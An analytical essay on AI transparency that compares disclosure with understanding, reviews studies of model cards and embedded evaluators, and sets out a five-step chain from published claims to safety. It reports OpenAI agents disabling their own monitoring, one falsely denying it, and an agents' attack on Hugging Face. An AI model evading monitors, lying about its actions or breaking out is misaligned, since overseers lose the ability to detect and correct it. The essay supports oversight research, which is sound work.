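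The survey also asked people which kinds of transparency would help them most in particular situations. In one, a chatbot answers a question about the magnetic north pole. In another, which only ordinary users saw, it lists possible causes of a headache that has lasted four hours. Builders instead had to choose a model for a customer-service chatbot. These are the shares of people who put each option among their top three:

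| Option | North pole, everyone | Headache, ordinary users | Choosing a model, builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the answer | 74% | 66% | 55% |
| Sources | 64% | 74% | 43% |
| A statement of confidence | 48% | 39% | 48% |
| Limits on proper use | 14% | 44% | 38% |
| Information on training data | 20% | 22% | 31% |
| A public document on the system | 6% | 6% | 12% |

Hardly anyone chose the public document, even among builders comparing models, but many people wanted information that such a document would contain. For the headache question, 44% chose a statement of what the system should and shouldn't be used for, a standard part of model cards since 2018. People may want this information in one sentence when they have a decision to make, rather than through a link to a long report.

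The popularity of explanations needs more cautious interpretation. In the north pole example, the explanation is that the chatbot reviewed several sources and chose the one with the strongest scientific consensus. A language model could generate that sentence whether or not it had done so. The people who chose this option wanted a reason for the answer, but the survey did not measure whether they would be satisfied with one unconnected to the model's computation.

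Smith and colleagues conclude that all three groups share a similar understanding of what transparency means. Their evidence is mainly that the groups chose similar goals from a fixed list, with privacy near the top for each. But two people could agree that transparency should protect privacy and still mean different things by transparency, if one is thinking of a clear privacy policy and the other of an inspection of what the model has memorised.

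In a focus group, 20 ordinary users could name their own wishes for transparency. They asked for sources, confidence scores and plain explanations of answers, but also wanted to know where companies store their data and who holds those companies to account. They grouped all of this under transparency and don't seem to have separated facts about the company from reasons for an answer. This does little harm for most of their requests, because a company can disclose where it keeps people's data and a chatbot can link to a source without anyone understanding the model's internals.

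The survey also measured how far people thought existing products fell short. For each of 13 features, the team took its importance on a scale of 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said their AI tool had it. The average gap was 35 points for ordinary users and 17 for builders. These figures don't separate missing information from information that people haven't found. They also leave out everyone who didn't know whether a feature existed, which for public documentation was 97 of the 400 respondents.

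### What builders of AI agents call "inner workings"

The builders interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, from June 2026, disagreed much more openly about the word "transparency." All 13 worked at one large technology company and had built systems in which several language models, or agents, work together. Eight had technical jobs, and the other five included product managers and designers.

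Three participants described forms of disclosure. One wanted to tell users what a tool cannot do, another praised model cards because they describe the training data, suitable uses and possible biases, and a third wanted open code and everything else needed to repeat a test. But a participant who thought transparency was mainly for developers wanted them to "see the inner workings rather than hide them", and another wanted to know at every moment what information an agent had when it made a decision.

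Participants wanted to see which information an agent had fetched, which tool it had picked, and what the agents had written to each other. A system can record all of this in a log, so the examples suggest that participants weren't asking for interpretability research, even though the request sounds like it. If one agent tells another to cancel an order, the log may show that the first agent had just read an email from the customer. That is often enough to find the fault, although the log won't show how the model turned the email into that instruction.

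"Inner workings" can therefore mean the inside of a system made up of models, while the inside of each model stays as obscure as before. The log is disclosure in the usual sense only if the company shares it with someone. Participants sometimes wanted logs to show why a system did something as well as what it did, and one described transparency as showing how an answer came about. Confusing a record with an explanation could matter here, because a developer with a complete log may think it explains a decision when it only records the steps around it.

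The title comes from a participant who thought that transparency was essential for long-term trust, but that customers first want proof that a system works. Another said developers usually start to care about transparency when something goes wrong. If so, people may want the information when it is hardest to recover. The IBM developers, for example, had trouble remembering what they had done to their data. All 13 participants worked for the same company, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

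### What a test of understanding would need

The studies differ in how well they can isolate the effect of a document and how close they come to measuring understanding.

| Study | Comparison | Closest it came to testing understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Models with and without new cards | None, since it counted downloads |
| Boyd | Engineers with and without a datasheet | Whether they noticed problems in a dataset |
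| Bhat and colleagues | Writers with and without a tool | Whether they corrected errors in a card |
| Crisan and colleagues | Two cards, always in the same order | Whether readers could say what the model did |
| Hind and colleagues | None | None, since it studied writers |
| Smith and colleagues | Groups with different roles | Whether people knew that the documents existed |
| *So There's a Catch-22 Here* | None | None, since it asked for views |

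Boyd's experiment is the best evidence that readers can learn something from a document. The DocML study is weaker evidence that reminders can change what writers include. None of the seven studies tested whether readers gained any understanding of a model's internals.

Researchers who study explanations already have ways to test understanding, and *So There's a Catch-22 Here* lists some of them. They can ask people to predict a model's output for a new input, say what would happen if one fact changed, rank the factors that influenced a result, or find an error. An experiment on documentation could use these tasks. Half the participants would read a model card, half would read an equally long but less relevant text, and both groups would then predict where the model fails. A good card should help, since its test results describe where the model is weak.

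Success would still only show that readers knew more about the model's behaviour. A harder test would be to have them predict what happens to the output when researchers suppress a particular internal pattern. An ordinary model card wouldn't help with this, but some of Anthropic's recent system cards report findings from inside the model, so the experiment would make more sense with those. One group could read the whole card and another the same card without the pages on those findings. If both groups predicted equally well, readers would have learned about the research from the extra pages without understanding the model any better.

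## Whether more disclosure shows progress in safety

A long and candid system card can't by itself show that a model has become safer, though readers may come away thinking it has. There are at least five steps between a developer publishing the card and the system being safer, and each needs its own evidence.

Suppose a company reports that its coding assistant deleted no customer files in 3,000 test tasks. (The company and its figures are invented.)

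| Step | What it means for this claim | Work that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The company published the statement | The figure is in the system card | Disclosure laws and disclosure audits |
| The statement is accurate | The company ran 3,000 tasks and counted correctly | Checks of test records, repeated tests, whistleblowers |
| It covers the relevant risk | Deleted files are the main danger, rather than leaked ones | Risk analysis, incident reports, outside reviews |
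| The tests predict behaviour in use | Customers' tasks resemble the test tasks | Monitoring after release, investigations of incidents |
| People understand the causes of the behaviour | Researchers know why the assistant leaves files alone | Controlled experiments and interpretability research |

A claim can pass the early steps and fail a later one. The company may have tested the assistant honestly on small, tidy projects, while its customers use it on old systems with no backups.

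Even tests that closely resemble real use leave some risk. If the assistant deletes files in a share p of all tasks, and the tasks don't affect each other, the chance of seeing no deletions in n tasks is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the deletion rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no deletions in 3,000 test tasks would be about 5%. Finding none therefore makes a rate above 0.1% unlikely, but a slightly lower rate is still quite possible. At 0.1%, a million customer tasks would lead to about 1,000 deletions. Readers can work this out only if the company publishes the number of tests as well as the result.

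The fifth step, understanding the model, is not always necessary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. AI developers can also reduce a risk without understanding the model, for example by not giving it permission to delete anything. Understanding matters more when a model may recognise a test and behave differently, or when people use it in ways that nobody tested. Understanding isn't sufficient either, because engineers may know exactly why a model does something dangerous and still not know how to stop it.

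A claim can also pass every step and be bad news. In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks increase, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The public learned more from these statements, mostly reasons for concern.

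### Where published safety claims have fallen short

Published statements are sometimes false, like Anthropic's original account of which puzzles it used to train Claude Opus 4.5. More often, they may be too vague to be true or false. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are far too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, an auditor could check the statement "the filter missed 12 of 4,000 dangerous requests", but not "our safeguards are robust".

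Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, also thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions about this risk. If so, a reader could confirm every sentence in a system card and still not know whether the company looked for the most serious problems.

A company can also draw a stronger conclusion than its evidence allows. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR read this part of the report along with some unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that METR does not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". The risk may still have been very low, but a reader who took the published rating as evidence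 of safety would have relied on an argument that METR found inadequate.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure of the fourth step. OpenAI let some of its staff use a model trained to work on tasks for a long time, and they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests.

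If OpenAI had published only the earlier test results, those results could have been complete and correct and still have misled readers. A disclosure audit would not have revealed the problem, because the company did not know about the missing failures either.

### A disclosure without an explanation

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two AI agents working inside the company had weakened the systems that monitor agents for misbehaviour. One incident happened on 3 October, and OpenAI discovered the other on 6 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News report. One of the agents falsely denied what it had done.

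OpenAI disclosed a lot about these incidents. It named the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and described the tasks and the instructions that the agents had misread as permission. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* that OpenAI did not class the incidents among its most severe. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI also admitted that no automatic system had stopped either agent, and that it had seen several cases of agents starting new software with monitoring switched off.

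OpenAI was still trying to find out whether its agents had disabled their safety monitors because they were simply overzealous in following instructions or because they had a particular tendency to evade monitoring, CNA reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior," the company wrote.

This disclosure does well on most of the five steps, and only the last is clearly missing. OpenAI published the information, and it concerns a serious risk, since a company that loses its monitoring may not notice other failures. Outsiders can't easily confirm the details. OpenAI might have understated the incident, but it had little reason to invent an embarrassing one. The evidence comes from real work rather than a test, so there is less doubt that it applies to real use.

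The missing explanation matters because the two possible causes call for different remedies. If the agents did not understand why monitoring was important, clearer instructions might be enough. If they tend to evade monitoring, clearer instructions might prevent these two mistakes, but the agents might still evade monitoring elsewhere.

Help Net Security lists three ways in which OpenAI plans to investigate:

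- It will build paired evaluations. OpenAI could, for example, give agents two nearly identical tasks in which the component at risk is a safety monitor in one and an ordinary program in the other. If agents removed both equally often, carelessness would be the likelier cause.
- It will restart agents from the same point many times to see how they continue. This can show whether the behaviour was a rare accident or what the model usually does in that situation.
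- It will examine the models' internal activations, the numbers that a network computes while it works.

Only examining activations would make the model's internals more transparent. The other two methods study behaviour and might well settle the question first.

Before it could explain its coding agents' behavior, OpenAI changed the program that reviews their actions to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate for every category of work. These measures may make its systems safer even if nobody finds out why the agents behaved as they did. But OpenAI could have taken the same measures without telling anyone, so the publication is not what makes the agents safer.

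### Progress in reading neurons

In the same month, interpretability research advanced without directly affecting disclosure. Researchers had long thought that a network's individual neurons usually mix unrelated concepts, so one neuron might respond to both legal language and pictures of cats. This would make it hopeless to read a network neuron by neuron.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued against this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two cases and estimates that, counted this way, roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. Researchers at Anthropic separately found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

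If these findings hold for other models, they could make interpretability research considerably easier, but they support only part of the fifth step. Knowing what each neuron does is a bit like knowing every employee's job title. It helps an investigator find out why a company made a decision, but the investigator still has to trace how the employees worked together.

The finding that neurons are easier to read than previously thought also does not change what companies must disclose under the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. It does not require any developer to publish its training data or report an incident.

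### Three conclusions that don't follow

When "transparency" covers both disclosure and understanding, people can easily draw conclusions about one from evidence about the other, or conclusions about safety from evidence about either. Nobody seems to have counted how often they do this.

A longer system card does not necessarily mean a safer model. System cards have grown partly because more capable models need more tests, and a company that finds more problems has more to report. For example, Anthropic's long card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came with a higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models than before.

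Zvi Mowshowitz came close to this inference, but more carefully, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026. Mowshowitz called the report a "moderately positive update", provided that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all.

This is reasonable, because whether a report should reassure a reader depends on what it contains and what the reader expected, not on its length. A report of six serious problems is good news to someone who expected ten and bad news to someone who expected two. Mowshowitz's condition also matters, since a report that omitted the four worst problems would wrongly reassure the reader who expected ten.

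A lower disclosure score does not necessarily mean that people understand the models less. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The company lost points in their index for such omissions, but withholding its electricity use from the public did not reduce its engineers' understanding of the model. A company's rank is also a poor guide to how well its models are understood. IBM scored about twice as many points as Anthropic, even though Anthropic publishes research on the inner workings of its models.

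Less disclosure can still slow the growth of public understanding, even though the score does not measure that understanding. If a company stops releasing its weights or the code for its tests, outside researchers will find its models harder to study.

Interpretability can advance without AI companies disclosing more. If a newspaper reported the neuron findings under the headline "AI becomes more transparent", readers might wrongly conclude that AI companies had become more forthcoming. Cammarata studied a model whose weights were already public, so the work did not depend on any company deciding to reveal more. Researchers who publish their methods disclose something useful, but they don't disclose the data, tests or incidents of the companies that might use those methods.

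### How disclosure can improve safety indirectly

A defender of disclosure could accept all of this and still argue that publication makes AI safer in the long run, because outsiders can criticise what they read, other companies can learn from published failures, and courts can hold a company responsible. There is some evidence for each of these claims.

METR's criticism seems to have affected what Anthropic wrote. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February risk report. One reviewed the report as METR first received it, and the other took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make in the public version. METR's list of publications includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. A company that has to defend its reasoning may discover that it needs another test, although a better-argued report does not in itself make a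 model safer.

The best evidence that a public account of one company's failure can lead a competitor to look for similar failures in its own records comes from the Hugging Face attack. After the attack became public, Anthropic audited 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found incidents to disclose, according to The Next Web. The Next Web adds that manual audits and outside researchers, not automated detection, had found all of the two companies' agent breakouts up to then. A company that relied on automatic alarms therefore had good reason to check by hand.

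Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies read their competitors' papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how to train and monitor models, but that these documents usually lack the practical details the researchers need. Companies learn from each other mainly through public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Cotra also wants scientists outside the companies to take part, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from faster progress.

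California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Public information about incidents makes such lawsuits easier to bring, and the lawsuits can make carelessness expensive.

But liability can also discourage disclosure. A company that voluntarily publishes its failures may give its opponents evidence against it, while a more secretive competitor does not. This is a good argument for legal duties to report incidents, which apply to both companies.

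The indirect argument is convincing, but it treats disclosure as a cause of later improvements, not as evidence that a system is already safe, which is how readers of system cards may be tempted to treat it. For example, when OpenAI discloses that agents have weakened its monitoring, other companies may fix the same weakness, but the disclosure also shows that OpenAI's systems were less safe than outsiders had thought.

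### Evaluators inside the companies

Some of the evidence for the middle steps will probably never be public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The company therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and conclusions on the public's behalf.

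People often call these outsiders embedded evaluators because they work inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a related arrangement that METR had already tried in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

Anthropic's new arrangement with METR goes further. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited access, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works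 on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The table shows the steps that some of the evaluators' work could support.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Steps it could support |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | Accuracy, relevant risks, whether tests predict behaviour |
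| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Accuracy and coverage of that risk |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Relevant risks, whether existing tests missed anything |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of tests for deception and similar behaviour | Relevant risks, whether tests predict behaviour |
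| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against safeguards during training, tests and internal use | Whether tests predict behaviour, and partly its causes |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Causes |

Embedded evaluators can probably help most with checking whether disclosures are accurate. If a company reports that it ran 3,000 tests, an evaluator with access to the records can count them, while an outsider has to take the company's word for it. Evaluators may also hear about problems the company never published. Anthropic expects its embedded evaluators to speak directly to employees, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and find blind spots (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

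They can also help with the fourth step, because they can compare test results with what models do in everyday work. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will look for attempts at subversion in tests and during internal use, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If it finds several attempts in the internal records but none in the tests, the tests are poor predictors of what models do in everyday work.

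Transluce has much less freedom at OpenAI than METR has at Anthropic. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

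According to Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made a similar complaint.

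Redactions limit how much the public gains from disclosure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its November estimate of how fast the company was progressing. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details might show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious reason, but Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decides what to remove.

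Because so much evidence is missing, readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they should not have to trust their difficult scientific judgements too. Published evidence also makes it easier to notice when an evaluator is too friendly to the company.

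That concern is realistic because the companies choose their evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, but the companies it examines give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and a company could refuse to invite it back. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what evaluators should see or report.

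Giving evaluators inside access can also lead to fixes that the public can't confirm. In an earlier pilot, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, which OpenAI says it has since fixed. The evaluators have not verified the fixes, and the public received a broad summary of their 61-page report, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

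Embedded evaluators currently help least with the fifth step. From records and employees, they can learn what a company knows about its models, but not causes that the company hasn't discovered. METR has no access to the architecture of Anthropic's models, which may make findings about their internals harder to check. Goodfire's researchers will study model internals at OpenAI, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though some findings will be published during the work. They might help explain behaviour like that of the agents in October, but their stated task is to monitor and debug training, and OpenAI has not promised that anyone will publish an explanation.
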